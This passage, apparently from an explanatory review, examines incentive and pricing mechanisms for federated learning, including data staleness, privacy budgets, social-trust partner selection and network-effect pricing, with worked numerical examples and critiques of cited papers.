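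The test compares ways of setting prices and does not include a method that pays a fixed group, so it doesn't measure how much bias such a method would cause. The devices also took part as often as the formula prescribed, and nobody had to decide whether a price was worth accepting. Luo and colleagues also report higher total payoffs for learners. On MNIST the gain over uniform pricing was 77,975, although the server's whole budget was 40. Nearly all of that gain must come from the value they assumed learners place on a better model, which averaged 30,000 per unit of improvement.

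The server has complete information in this game. It knows every learner's cost, value, amount of data and influence on the model, and calculates each q from them. A mistake would affect the model as well as the payments. If a learner takes part half as often as the server expects, its data gets half the weight it should, and some of the bias returns. The server could reduce this error by counting how often each learner takes part.

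### Fresh data and private data

Old data can be worth less than new data, for example when a keyboard has to learn new slang. In *Degree of Staleness-Aware Data Updating in Federated Learning*, Liu and Wang (2025) let the server choose how much to pay out each round and what share of old data learners may keep from one round to the next. Learners choose how much new data to collect. They split the payment in proportion to all the data they hold, old or new, so the payment does not reward freshness and the server has to rely on the limit on old data to encourage it.

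New data has a staleness of 1, which rises by 1 each round. If a learner keeps a share k of its data each round and replaces the rest, the average staleness settles at 1/(1 − k). In the main simulation, with 15 learners, the server did best when it let them keep 52%, for an average staleness of 2.1. Keeping 92% would raise the average to 12.5. For the same payment, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, was lower when learners kept 12%, because they had too little data, and when they kept 92%, because the data was too old.

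To imitate ageing data, Liu and Wang made the images progressively blurrier and introduced new classes during training. When the task was very time-sensitive, updating the data raised accuracy on MNIST from 57.9% to 91.8%. When it was not time-sensitive at all, the server bought no new data and accuracy stayed at 91.6%. The baseline was learners who never updated their data, so the results show the value of fresh data more than that of this way of paying for it. The server also cannot see what is on the devices, so a learner that secretly kept its old data would have a larger stock and earn a larger share.

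In *FEDBUD* (Liu and Wang, 2026), the server pays for data and privacy together. Learners add random noise to their updates to hide individual examples. Each learner chooses its batch size B, the number of examples behind an update, and its privacy budget ε, where a larger ε means less noise and less privacy. The noise is inversely proportional to B·ε, because hiding any one example takes less noise when the update is based on many. The server divides its payment in proportion to log(B·ε), so a learner earns the same by raising either B or ε by a given percentage. Learners who worry more about privacy choose a smaller ε.

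In a simulation with 100 learners on CIFAR-10, the total payment fell from 399 million to 38 million units as the server put more weight on saving money, while the model's error rose by only 1.3%. Most of the larger payment had therefore done little to reduce the error. Liu and Wang also derive an error term for how much the learners' data differ, but they leave it out of the server's cost. Their server therefore pays for more data and less noise, but would have no reason to pay extra for the village phone.

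### Letting learners choose among themselves

In *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, learners choose how much data to use without a leader or a price. Their reward is the benefit they get from everybody's data. In each round they train as usual, see how much data the others used, and adjust their amount slightly in the direction that raises their payoff. When the game has a unique equilibrium, the amounts approach it at a steady percentage rate while the model is still training.

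The server weights learners by the amount of data they use, as usual, so the equilibrium also determines whose data the model fits. If the city phones use all 100 photos and the village phone, which has a higher cost, uses only 20, the village phone's weight is 0.25. Dividing by q, as Luo and colleagues do, would bring it back to 0.4, but here the model is meant to fit whatever mix the learners choose. The convergence proof guarantees only that training reaches the best model for that mix.

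The guarantee of a unique equilibrium also requires payoffs with enough curvature, which the paper's own examples lack. Their benefits and costs are both linear, so there would be many equilibria whenever a learner's benefit from one more training example exactly equals its cost. To handle this, the paper adds a small term to each learner's adjustment that steers the group towards the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, and shrinks the term over time. This avoids payments, but learners have to follow a rule that is not purely in their own interest.

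## How can a social graph pick trustworthy learning partners?

A server can count photos and rounds of training, but it can't check whether the labels are right. In the games described so far, a learner with mislabelled photos could pass the accuracy test and might even get a higher price than a careful one. The learner's friends may have better information about its reliability than the server has. *Friend-as-Learner*, by Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), uses social ties to choose the learners.

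The framework starts from a social graph, a network whose links record how much users trust each other. It matches partners who trust one another and want a model for a similar task. A Stackelberg game then sets the payment, and learners benefit when people they are connected to also take part. In their survey *Trustworthy Federated Learning*, Tariq, Serhani and colleagues (2023) write that the game covers both complete and incomplete information. According to Wang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Social-Aware Clustered Federated Learning with Customized Privacy Preservation*, the game is meant to keep the buyer's payments low while encouraging devices to contribute resources.

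Lin and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The survey lists improved accuracy among the results but gives no figures. The improvement could come from better partners or from learners working harder for their pay, so a test of the selection step would have to keep payments fixed.

### From contacts to a trust score

Wang and colleagues give a complete recipe for the trust score in their own system. Users rate each interaction with another user, such as sharing a photo or playing an online game, as positive or negative. Each interaction has a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks exponentially with age. Direct trust is

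e = (weights of positive interactions − ν · weights of negative ones) / number of interactions

or zero if this comes out negative. The factor ν is the penalty for bad experiences.

Suppose two users had eight good interactions and two bad ones today, and ν is 2. Direct trust is then (8 − 4)/10 = 0.4. Once all the weights have fallen to a half, it drops to 0.2, because every interaction still counts fully in the denominator. Oddly, this means that a hundred good interactions with a friend over several years, with an average weight of 0.5, give a trust of 0.5, while a single good interaction with a stranger today gives 1. Adding five to the denominator would lower the friend's score to 0.48 and the stranger's to 0.17.

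Most pairs of users have rarely or never interacted directly, so Wang and colleagues add indirect trust through common friends, calculated by multiplying the trust values along the chain. If a user trusts a friend at 0.9 and the friend trusts a third person at 0.8, the user's indirect trust in that person is 0.72. Multiplying keeps indirect trust low when one link is weak. If the friend trusts the third person at only 0.2, the product is 0.18, while the average would be 0.55. When two users have several common friends, the indirect trust is the average of the products.

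The final score is a weighted sum of the two,

α = ω · e + (1 − ω) · τ

where τ is the indirect trust. With ω = 0.5, a complete stranger with an indirect trust of 0.72 gets 0.36, and somebody with the same indirect trust and a direct trust of 0.4 gets 0.56.

Trust may also run in only one direction, since ratings are subjective. *Central Server Free Federated Learning over Single-sided Trust Social Networks* (He, Tan and Tang, 2019) presents a training method for networks in which A trusts B but B may not trust A. A framework that requires mutual trust has to combine the two scores into one. Using the lower score is the cautious choice, because a 0.9 in one direction then can't make up for a 0.2 in the other.

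### Weighing trust against similarity

The next factor is task similarity, which can be scored by dividing the number of categories two tasks share by the number that occur in at least one of them. If two people each want to recognize ten bird species and eight are the same, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

Two learners can have similar tasks without having similar data. Two birdwatchers with the same list of birds help each other most if one lives on the coast and the other in the mountains. If they photograph the same garden, the second person's photos add little. A score that compared their photos instead of their lists would rank a neighbour who photographs the same garden above a more useful partner who lives elsewhere.

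Choosing a partner then requires combining the two scores. For example, candidate A may be trusted but have a rather different task, while candidate B has a closer task but is less trusted.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Similarity | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Passes a minimum trust of 0.7 | yes | no |

B ranks first by the product or the average, and A ranks first by the minimum. In a weighted average, A ranks first once trust has more than 57% of the weight.

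Which rule is better depends on how much harm a dishonest update does. Read trust as the probability that a learner sends an honest update, and similarity as the value of that update. The product is then the expected value, provided that a dishonest update is merely useless. If it does damage d, the expected values are

A: 0.36 − 0.1d

B: 0.48 − 0.4d

A is better when d is more than 0.4, meaning that a dishonest update does more than 40% as much harm as a perfectly matched honest one does good. So a minimum makes sense where one bad learner could ruin the model. If learners do nothing worse than drop out, the same minimum would reject B for little reason.

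A fixed minimum can leave hardly anyone in a loosely connected neighbourhood and far too many people in a dense one. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) therefore combines it with a quota. Devices average their models directly with each other. Each device first keeps only the neighbours it can reach reliably and whose reports about the network it trusts. It then works with at most a fixed number of them and gives all others a weight of zero. Trust here is narrower than friendship and concerns only whether a neighbour is truthful about who is connected to whom.

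### Learners the server has never met

A server can score only devices it has information about. *Multi-Tier Client Selection for Mobile Federated Learning Networks* (Gao, Zhao and Yu, 2023) presents SocFedCS, a system in which those devices recommend others that are new to the server. SocFedCS rates the trust between two devices from 0 to 1, based on how often they communicate.

Recommendations stop after two steps, from the server to a device it trusts and from that device to another it trusts. If each person has 200 friends, roughly the Facebook average according to Wang and colleagues, two steps reach up to 40,000 people and three reach up to 8 million. But trust along a chain is the product of the trust in each link, so if every link has a trust of 0.8, it falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.51 after three.

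In each round, every known device compares its own cost with the costs of its trusted contacts and proposes whichever device has the lowest. The cost is a weighted sum of time and energy, plus a fixed penalty if the server does not know the device. The server then picks the 14 best candidates. It also keeps a tally for each known device, which rises in rounds when the server picks neither that device nor any of its contacts, and a high tally improves the device's chances later. Any contact with a trust level above zero is eligible, but the ranking depends only on the cost and the tally, not on how trusted the contact is.

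The simulation had 40 known and 80 unknown devices moving around within 100 metres of the server. Each known device had a 70% chance of a tie to each unknown one, so on average it could recommend any of 56. The methods in the comparison chose only among the 40 known devices. These are averages over four sets of images:

| Method | Cost | Accuracy, data evenly mixed | Accuracy, data uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
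| Greedy: cheapest known devices | 3.12 | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Oort: known devices that have contributed most | 3.77 | 78.2% | 67.8% |
| FedCS: as many known devices as can meet a deadline | 4.92 | 78.7% | 69.0% |
| SocFedCS: known and recommended devices | 2.73 | 81.0% | 70.8% |

Gao and colleagues report that SocFedCS had a 12.24% lower cost and an accuracy 2.06 percentage points higher than the best baseline. The cost comparison is with Greedy and the accuracy comparison is with FedCS, but on average SocFedCS did better than both methods on both measures.

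Trust may explain little of this result. The other methods could not use the data on two thirds of the devices, and a larger pool also contains more cheap devices. A comparison with random recommendations from the same 120 devices would show whether trust adds anything.

In the simulation, Gao and colleagues also assumed that trusted devices hold better data, and gave less trusted devices a larger share of wrong labels. They almost certainly did not use the formula they print for this, which sets a device's share of wrong labels to one minus its share of all the trust in the network. With 40 known devices, the average share of trust is one fortieth, so 97.5% of a typical known device's labels would be wrong. A model trained on such labels would not reach the 97.7% accuracy they report on MNIST.

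*Learner Referral for Cost-Effective Federated Learning Over Hierarchical IoT Networks* (2023) also uses recommendations and adds a separate level for the relationship between a device and the server.

In SocFedCS, a known device follows the ranking rule. If its owner were paid for each successful recommendation, they would have a reason to recommend whoever the server was most likely to accept, regardless of the quality of their data. The server could withhold part of the payment until it had seen a few of the friend's updates.

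### Friends who mix their updates

Wang and colleagues use trust to decide how much noise learners add to their updates for privacy. If learners don't trust the server, they all have to add a lot of noise, which makes the model worse. In this system, friends form clusters, and the members of each cluster send their updates to the member with the most ties in the group. This cluster head sends the average to the server, so the server never sees any individual member's update.

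A member whose trust in the head reaches a certain cut-off sends its update without any noise. Below the cut-off, the member adds noise according to its trust α. The privacy budget is

ε = θ₁ · α/(α + θ₂)

and the noise is proportional to 1/ε. With θ₂ = 0.5, for example, a member with a trust of 0.1 adds three times as much noise as one with a trust of 0.5. People who belong to no cluster send their updates straight to the server with the maximum amount of noise. Because the noise drops to zero at the cut-off, a small error in the trust score there can decide whether a member has any protection from the head at all.

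Clusters also earn more because the server pays each one for the total quality of its members' updates, which improves with less noise. The cluster subtracts a communication cost for each member from this payment. Everyone first receives what they would have earned alone, then the head gets a bonus, and the members split the rest in proportion to the quality of their updates.

Suppose three friends would earn 5 each alone, and their updates are worth 8 each in a cluster with a communication cost of 1 per member. The cluster has 24 − 3 = 21 to distribute, which is 6 more than the three would earn separately. The head gets a bonus of 0.6, and all three split the remaining 5.4 equally, so the head ends up with 7.4 and the other two with 6.8 each.

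Each learner starts alone and applies to the cluster that would pay them best, which accepts or refuses. This continues until nobody wants to move. Wang and colleagues argue that a single cluster of all learners would not last because its communication cost would be very high and most members would have little trust in the head. Only the second reason applies in their model, where the communication cost per member doesn't depend on the cluster's size. The Facebook network they use, which has over 88,000 ties, is good evidence for that reason, since even the best-connected person has only 1,045 contacts, about a quarter of the network's 4,039 people.

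Wang and colleagues report better models and higher payoffs in experiments with this network, MNIST and CIFAR-10. But mixing gives weaker protection than noise. In the earlier word-count example, the average of three friends' updates would still show every word any of them typed, though not who typed it. The head also sees each friend's update separately, and some people would rather show their typing to a distant company than to a friend. Wang and colleagues mention a secure processor as an alternative head, which would hide the updates from other people. Secure aggregation would also hide single updates from the server, and nobody would have to show theirs to a friend.

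### Trusting a person and trusting their data

People trust their friends for reasons unrelated to how well those friends take or label photos. An honest friend may still have a scratched lens or mislabel a gull's species. SocFedCS uses frequency of contact, which is an even weaker sign than friendship because two colleagues who argue by message every day would get a high score.

Social trust is easier to defend as a first guess. Tariq and colleagues point out that reputation systems have a cold-start problem because a new learner has no record to judge. A friend's recommendation can stand in until the learner has one. Suppose the server treats a recommendation of 0.8 as if it had already seen five updates from the learner, four of them good. If only 5 of the next 20 updates are good, the score falls to (4 + 5)/25 = 0.36, since the learner's own work now counts four times as much as the recommendation.

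The record has to come from the updates. Among the methods in the survey, TrustRe bases a learner's reputation on the quality of its trained model, and RFFL compares the direction of each update with the average of all updates and removes learners that differ too much. RFFL could remove the village phone from the earlier example. Once the model's weight has passed 0.2, the three city phones lower it and the village phone raises it, so the village phone's update looks wrong even though its photos are correct.

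Researchers are still working on how to identify trustworthy partners. Khalifa University (2025) describes a system for smart cities and mobile networks that is meant to tell reliable devices from malicious ones automatically. Hadi Otrok, one of its developers, says this is needed because "one bad actor can poison the model for everyone."

### Friends with the same photos

Friends often live in the same place and do the same things, so their data may be alike. Suppose the three city owners know each other well and the village owner knows just one of them, and only slightly. A minimum trust of 0.7 then leaves out the village phone, and the model's weight settles at 0.2 instead of 0.4. Task similarity doesn't help, because all four owners want the same model. Tariq and colleagues warn that selecting learners by a threshold can under-represent some groups or exclude them.

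The clusters of Wang and colleagues exclude nobody, but they still put isolated people at a disadvantage. The village owner, who has no trusted friends, adds the maximum noise. Noise lowers the quality of an update, and the server gives lower-quality updates less weight, so the only unusual photos in the group would count for less.

One answer is to use trust only to rule out partners, then choose among the rest by what their data adds. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Graph Discovery in D2D-Enabled Federated Learning*, Wagle, Das and colleagues (2025) let devices learn by trial and error which direct links to use, to send the most useful examples over reliable links within limits set by trust. This could help the village phone if somebody trusts it enough to open a link. However, exchanging examples requires more trust than exchanging only model updates.

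Friends can also be useful because their devices are different. *Social-aware Federated Learning* (Ottun, Mane and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people whose own devices can't collect suitable data, for instance in healthcare or city monitoring, pass the task on to their social connections. The paper includes a user study with 30 participants. A friend with a better sensor or a different daily route would then be more valuable than one with the same habits.

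### Fake friends

Anyone who can raise a trust score can get into the training. Tariq and colleagues list several attacks on trust scores, including Sybil attacks, in which one person runs many accounts, and bad-mouthing, in which users give honest people undeserved negative ratings. In an on-off attack, an account behaves well until it has earned enough trust to do damage.

The scores above look easy to manipulate. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a fake account gets a direct trust of 1 after just one friendly exchange. Where trust depends on frequency of contact, two fake accounts can raise their trust by messaging each other constantly. In SocFedCS, known devices recommend the contact that would use the least time and energy, so a fake device that claims a fast, efficient processor would rank first.

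Still, winning over a real person takes more work than opening an account. SocFedCS also lets each known device recommend only one candidate per round, so an attacker with a thousand accounts would need recommendations from 14 known devices to fill a round. Without this limit, one careless owner could let in all thousand accounts.

The server can also make cheating expensive. In one scheme from the survey, all learners pay a deposit, and those without a good record pay up to three times as much as the others. This would discourage some attackers, but a high deposit would also keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it, possibly including the learners that payment was meant to attract.

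### The graph as private data

Federated learning protects privacy by keeping people's data on their devices, so collecting a list of all their friends to run it would conflict with that aim. Records of who talks to whom can reveal a love affair, an illness or membership of a political group. Task similarity can be just as revealing if the task is, for example, to predict blood sugar. The score of Wang and colleagues also uses common friends who take no part in the training and never agreed to help with it.

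No device or server needs to hold the whole graph. A known device can compare its contacts locally and send the server a single name. Wang and colleagues stop at friends of friends, partly to protect privacy, and the method of He and colleagues works without a central server.

Even one recommendation reveals to the server that two people know each other. In SocFedCS, the cheapest available contact changes as devices move around and go offline, so a known device would recommend different people in different rounds. After a few hundred rounds, the server could reconstruct much of the social graph.

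## How do ties between learners change the price?

When learners gain from their friends' participation, as in the framework of Lin and colleagues, the server may be able to pay less. It may also benefit from paying some learners more if their participation leads others to join.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2018) work out both effects in *A Stackelberg Game Approach Towards Socially-Aware Incentive Mechanisms for Mobile Crowdsensing*. Their model is for crowdsensing, in which phones collect data for a service, rather than federated learning. In their example, drivers report their speed and location to an app. A driver gets better route advice if others on the same or nearby roads also report, but gains nothing from reports about distant roads. The participation level x could be how often a phone reports, or how many rounds a learner trains for, provided that learners benefit from their friends'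 work in the same way.

Learner i's payoff is

a·x_i − b·x_i² + Σ g_ij·x_i·x_j + r_i·x_i − c·x_i

The first two terms are the learner's benefit from taking part itself, with each extra unit adding less than the one before. The third is the social effect, summed over all other learners j, where the tie g_ij is the influence of learner j on learner i. The last two are the pay, at a price of r_i per unit, and the cost, at c per unit. The values of a and b may differ between learners. Everyone knows all these values, including the ties.

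### Friends who encourage each other

The learner adds participation until one more unit brings it nothing, which happens at

x_i = (a + r_i − c + Σ g_ij·x_j) / 2b

If this is negative, the learner stays out.

Two identical learners with a = 1, b = 1/2 and c = 2 would do nothing without pay, because the cost c is higher than a. At a price of 2 and with no tie between them, each chooses a participation level of 1. With a tie of 0.5, each chooses 1 plus half of the other's level. If both start at 1, they move to 1.5, then to 1.75, and approach 2. Nie and colleagues use the same procedure to compute the outcome for large groups.

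This settles only if the ties facing each learner add up to less than 2b, which is 1 in the example. With a tie of 1.2, the two learners would go from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep rising. Nie and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that batteries are limited, but a limited battery would only stop the increase once both phones were running at their maximum. It would not weaken the ties. The condition also means that a learner with 200 friends can have only weak ties to most of them.

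When the condition holds and everyone takes part, one formula gives all the participation levels at once:

x = (B − G)⁻¹(a + r − c1)

Here x, a and r are lists with one entry per learner, and 1 is a list of ones. B is a matrix with each learner's 2b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and G contains the ties. The inverse adds up all the rounds of encouragement. For the two learners with a tie of 0.5, it has 1.33 on the diagonal and 0.67 off the diagonal. So if the server raises only one learner's price by 1, that learner does 1.33 more and the other does 0.67 more, even though its own price hasn't changed.

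### The best price

The server's profit from each learner is

μ(s·x − t·x²) − r·x

The first unit of participation is worth about μs to the server, and μt determines how quickly the value of further units falls. Suppose μs = 5 and μt = 0.5 in the example. To get both learners to choose x, the server must offer r = 1 + (1 − g)x. Its profit per learner is 4x − (1.5 − g)x², which is highest at x = 2/(1.5 − g).

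| Tie (g) | Participation | Price | Server's profit per learner | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A stronger tie lowers the price and raises the server's profit. The learners also gain, because they do more paid work and benefit more from each other. The server's total payment to each learner rises from 3.11 to 4 despite the lower price.

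It would be natural to conclude that the server pays less because friends are cheaper to motivate, but that isn't why the price falls. Nie and colleagues assume that ties are equally strong in both directions. Their matrix formula for the best individual prices can then be rearranged into

r_i = (μs − a + c)/2 − μt·x_i

The ties affect the price only through x_i. They make learners do more, so additional work is worth less to the server and it offers a lower price. If t is zero, every unit is worth the same to the server, and the best price is (μs − a + c)/2, which does not depend on the ties. In the example, this price is 3 with or without the tie, but the tie still doubles participation, from 2 to 4, and the server's profit per learner, from 4 to 8.

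Ties between learners leave the price unchanged when they are equally strong both ways, because two effects cancel out. A learner whose friends take part needs less encouragement, so the server could pay it less. But the learner's own work also encourages those friends, which makes that work worth more to the server.

The result comes from the theory of pricing in networks. *Optimal Pricing in Networks with Externalities* (Candogan, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2011) studies a company selling a product, such as an online game, that people use more if their friends use it. Nie and colleagues take their payoff function from this model. Paying a learner 3 is the same as charging it −3, so a discount for a buyer corresponds to higher pay for a learner. Candogan and colleagues prove that when ties are symmetric, the best price for each buyer is halfway between a and the cost of production, so the seller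 can set it without knowing who is tied to whom.

Under these conditions, a server would not need the social graph to set prices, so it would have no reason to collect such sensitive data for that purpose. The graph becomes useful when each additional unit of work is worth less than the last. In the example with μt = 0.5 and a tie of 0.5, a server that ignored the tie would offer 2.33 instead of 2. It would buy more work than it wanted and earn 3.56 per learner instead of 4.

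*Strategic Dynamic Pricing with Network Effects* (2017) models customers who choose when to buy, and shows that the best sequence of prices depends on the network even if all ties are symmetric. Customers who gain a lot from other people's purchases prefer to wait until others have bought. A server that recruited learners in several waves might face the same problem.

### Influence and susceptibility

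Real influence is often one-sided. Many people may join because a well-known friend has joined, while that friend hardly notices them. The best individual price then has another term:

r_i = (μs − a + c)/2 − μt·x_i + ½·Σ(g_ji − g_ij)·x_j

The server pays a learner more the more it influences others, g_ji, because its work leads them to work more. It pays a learner less the more susceptible it is to others' influence, g_ij, because their participation already motivates it.

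Suppose the first of the two learners influences the second with a tie of 0.5, but not the other way round. The table compares the best individual prices with the best uniform price.

| | Uniform price | Individual prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the influential learner | 2.21 | 2.60 |
| Price for the susceptible learner | 2.21 | 1.80 |
| Influential learner's participation | 1.21 | 1.60 |
| Susceptible learner's participation | 1.82 | 1.60 |
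| Influential learner's payoff | 0.73 | 1.28 |
| Susceptible learner's payoff | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| Server's total profit | 6.06 | 6.40 |

With individual prices, both learners do the same amount of work for very different pay, but they end up equally well off because the susceptible learner's benefit from its friend makes up for its lower price. Participation and profit are the same as for two learners who influence each other with a tie of 0.25. The amount of work depends on the average strength of influence across the two directions, and the direction of influence determines how the pay is divided.

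Nie and colleagues also give a formula for one-way ties, but they treat the inverse matrix as symmetric in places where it isn't. With t = 0, the formula gives both learners here a price of 3, which contradicts their conclusion that influential learners should get more. Candogan and colleagues derive the one-way case correctly.

In larger networks, a learner's value depends on how well connected their friends are, as well as how many friends they have. Candogan and colleagues use Bonacich centrality, which counts a person's direct and indirect connections and gives less weight to longer chains. If everybody has the same a and b, buyers who influence highly central people get the best prices. A learner with three friends who are each connected to dozens of others may therefore deserve a higher price than one with ten friends who know nobody else.

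### One price for everyone

A uniform price is easier to run and to defend, since nobody has to explain why one friend gets 2.60 and the other 1.80. If all learners have the same a, the best uniform price is

r = c − a + (μs + a − c) / (2 + 2μt·m)

If everybody's price went up by 1, each learner's participation would rise by some amount, and m is the sum of the squares of these increases divided by the sum of the increases. In the one-way example the increases are 1 and 1.5, so m is 1.3 and the price is 2.21. Stronger ties raise m and so lower the price. When t = 0, the uniform price doesn't depend on ties, even if influence runs only one way. If learners differ in a, the server uses an average of a that gives more weight to learners whose participation has a larger effect on the whole group's.

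The uniform price in the example is very close to the average of the two individual prices, 2.20. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (2026) similarly shows that when competing platforms have weak network effects, a uniform price barely changes the average price but removes the differences due to people's positions in the network. Who gains from this depends on the market, because under individual pricing well-connected customers sometimes pay less than others and sometimes more.

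Uniform prices can also help learners as a group. Individual prices are low for keen learners (those with a high a) because they would do much of the work anyway. If the keenest learners are also the best connected, a uniform price raises their pay, so they do more and all their friends benefit. *Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025) has a corresponding result for buyers, in which banning individual prices harms the firm but benefits consumers overall if the more central group values the product more and the effects between people are strong enough.

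A low uniform price may drive some learners out. The formula of Nie and colleagues doesn't account for this because they assume that everyone takes part. Candogan and colleagues solve the equivalent problem for a seller, where a high price drives buyers out. Their method removes buyers one at a time, in the order in which they would stop buying, finds the best price for each remaining group, and picks the most profitable of these prices. The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of people, which is manageable for 50 learners but means about 10²⁴ steps for a million.

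Offering just two fixed prices, a normal and a better one, is harder than giving each learner their own price. The server would have to decide who gets the better price, and Candogan and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. Their approximate method earns at least 88% of the best possible profit on average, as long as no allowed combination of prices would lead to a loss.

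### Simulated networks

Nie and colleagues simulated a group of 50 learners with a cost of 15. They drew a and b from normal distributions with a mean of 15, and set μs to 2 and μt to 0.005. They drew the ties from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 1, so almost half of the ties were negative, meaning that the two learners discouraged each other from taking part.

Participation and profit rose as the average tie became stronger, and individual prices earned the server more than a uniform price. The prices for the 50 learners added up to about 50 however strong the ties were. This is because μt in the price formula is tiny compared with 2b, which is about 30, so the best price for an average learner is almost exactly (2 − 15 + 15)/2 = 1.

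The same formula suggests that individual prices did better mainly because learners differed in a. The server would offer nothing to a learner with a = 17 and 1.5 to one with a = 14, whoever their friends were. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that a server gains from knowing the social graph.

Nie and colleagues also conclude that network effects "tremendously stimulate" participation. But in their default setting, a learner has 49 ties with an average strength of 0.05, for a total of 2.45. If every tie had exactly the average strength, participation would be only 9% higher than without ties. They also report that total profit and total payments rise with the number of learners, but both would rise even if the learners had no ties.

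In another simulation, Nie and colleagues arranged the learners in a row and tied each one only to its neighbours, with the strongest ties in the middle. At a uniform price, learners in the middle took part the most. With individual prices, the server offered them less and those at the ends more. The ties are symmetric, so the learners in the middle influence others the most, although Nie and colleagues describe those at the ends as the most influential. Learners in the middle are offered a lower price because they already do more and additional work is worth less to the server. If the other parameters had their default values, this would change the price by about a millionth. The graph shows normalized values, which can make such a difference look large.

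Candogan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a seller gains by taking the network into account. Their most extreme case is a star, in which 99 people are connected only to one person at the centre. They report that when influence ran in only one direction, profit rose by 15% with b = 10 and a hundredfold with b = 5. When influence was symmetric, profit did not rise.

The hundredfold gain is almost certainly a mistake. The paper's own profit formulas give gains of 7% for b = 10 and 33% for b = 5. Using b where the formulas have 2b turns the 33% into exactly a hundredfold gain, because the network is then on the verge of the endless spiral described above. The same error would explain the reported gains of almost 15% and 40% for random one-way networks, where the correct formulas give roughly 3% and 7% for a large network. Knowing who influences whom still raises profit, but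 by much less than in these simulations.

### Does another participant always help?

So far, each learner has gained from its friends' work only in proportion to its own work. This makes sense for friends who enjoy doing something together, but it is harder to defend when the benefit is a better model that everybody receives. A learner then benefits from its friends' work whether or not it trains, so that work does not affect its decision to take part, and the server cannot offer a lower price because of it.

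In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game*, Hu, Ngo and colleagues (2023) consider learners who get the shared model only if they join. Each learner has a fixed cost of joining, and the gain over training alone depends on how many learners join, whether or not they are friends. Suppose the gain is 10·(1 − 1/K) when K learners join, four learners have a cost of 6, and a fifth has a cost of 9.

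If the learners expect two participants, the gain is 5 and nobody joins. If they expect three, the gain is 6.67 and the four learners with the lowest costs join. Having four participants raises the gain to 7.5, so they stay. The fifth learner stays out because the gain would be only 8 even with five participants. The group therefore ends up with either four participants or none, depending on what the learners expect.

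Hu and colleagues call the point between these outcomes a tipping point. The server has to pay only until the group is past it. In the example, it could cover the costs of three learners, for a total of 18. The fourth would then join without payment, and all four would stay after the payments stopped. The server could also promise to cover everyone's losses if fewer than three joined. This would work too, and would cost nothing if the learners believed it. The model of Nie and colleagues has no tipping point. Its learners can start with a small contribution and have no fixed cost to recover, and the limit on ties ensures a single equilibrium.

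Hu and colleagues prove their results for estimating an average together and for other problems in which more data always increases the gain. Their formula for the gain from estimating the average is wrong because it allows a gain larger than the learner's entire error. The correct gain is proportional to 1 − 1/K, as in the example, and also rises with every participant.

But another participant can also make the model worse. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, derive the error of a simple linear model trained by learners with different data. If each of K learners has D examples, the error is

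dγ²/(K·D) + (1 − 1/K)·σ²

d is the number of features in the data, γ² is the amount of random noise in the examples, and σ² measures how much learners' data differ. As more learners join, the noise averages out, but the shared model becomes more of a compromise and fits each learner's own data less well. The table shows the error for dγ² = 100 and σ² = 1.

| Participants | 50 examples each | 200 examples each |
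|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.95 |

Learners gain from working together if they have fewer than dγ²/σ² examples, which is 100 here. Those with 50 examples gain, while those with 200 would do better alone.

The two papers disagree about extra participants largely because they make different assumptions about what learners want. In Hu and colleagues' averaging problem, everybody wants the same answer for the whole population, so more data helps. Li and colleagues' formula suits learners who want a model for their own data. In the earlier photo example, a weight of 1.0 fits the village owner's data best, but the shared model uses 0.4. That is the right compromise for all four phones, but the owner might prefer to train alone.

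### Twenty small computers

When learners have different amounts of data, adding participants can raise the error at first and then lower it as more join. Li and colleagues tested this with 20 Raspberry Pis and averaged the results of 30 runs. On MNIST, all devices held the same mix of digits but had 50, 120 or 300 examples each. Five devices with 300 examples each trained first, and devices with 50 each then joined one by one. The error rose until four of them had joined and fell after that. When the first five devices had 120 examples each, every newcomer with 50 lowered the error.

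The paper's formula predicts much the same pattern, with the error highest at three newcomers and almost as high at four. Measurements on a neural network trained on photos of house numbers also followed the predicted trend, although the theory covers only linear models.

Weighting learners in proportion to their data, as McMahan and colleagues do, may be a simple way to prevent the rise. The formula is for an average that weights every learner equally, so the first few devices with little data add more noise than they remove. With proportional weights and data of the same kind, the noise term is dγ² divided by the total number of examples, so every newcomer reduces it. Li and colleagues state a training goal with these weights, but their formula doesn't match it. The rise in the measurements suggests that the devices' models may have been weighted equally there too.

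Weighting by the amount of data would not help when learners want different models. Some ties are then negative, because one learner's participation makes the model worse for another. The price formula for one-way influence would reduce the pay of the learner causing the harm. Li and colleagues also allow the reward for taking part to be negative.

In this scheme, people can also buy the finished model instead of training it. The buyers' money pays the participants, and the platform sets prices so that everyone gets an equal share of the total gain, whether they train or buy. If the total gain is positive, the platform does not have to add any money.

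On MNIST, the new mechanism raised the total gain by up to 352% and cut the platform's incentive costs by 93%. *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects*, the 2024 version of the work, reports improvements of up to 149%. Both comparisons are with systems where only participants get the model, so much of the difference may come from selling copies to everyone else. The mechanism also did better than two others that allowed buying, especially when taking part was expensive.

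The size of the gain depends heavily on how much people value accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the value of the model is 40 divided by the 16th power of its error, so reducing the error by 1% makes the model worth 17% more. Few phone owners would notice or pay for such a small improvement.

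## What if the server does not know who influences whom?

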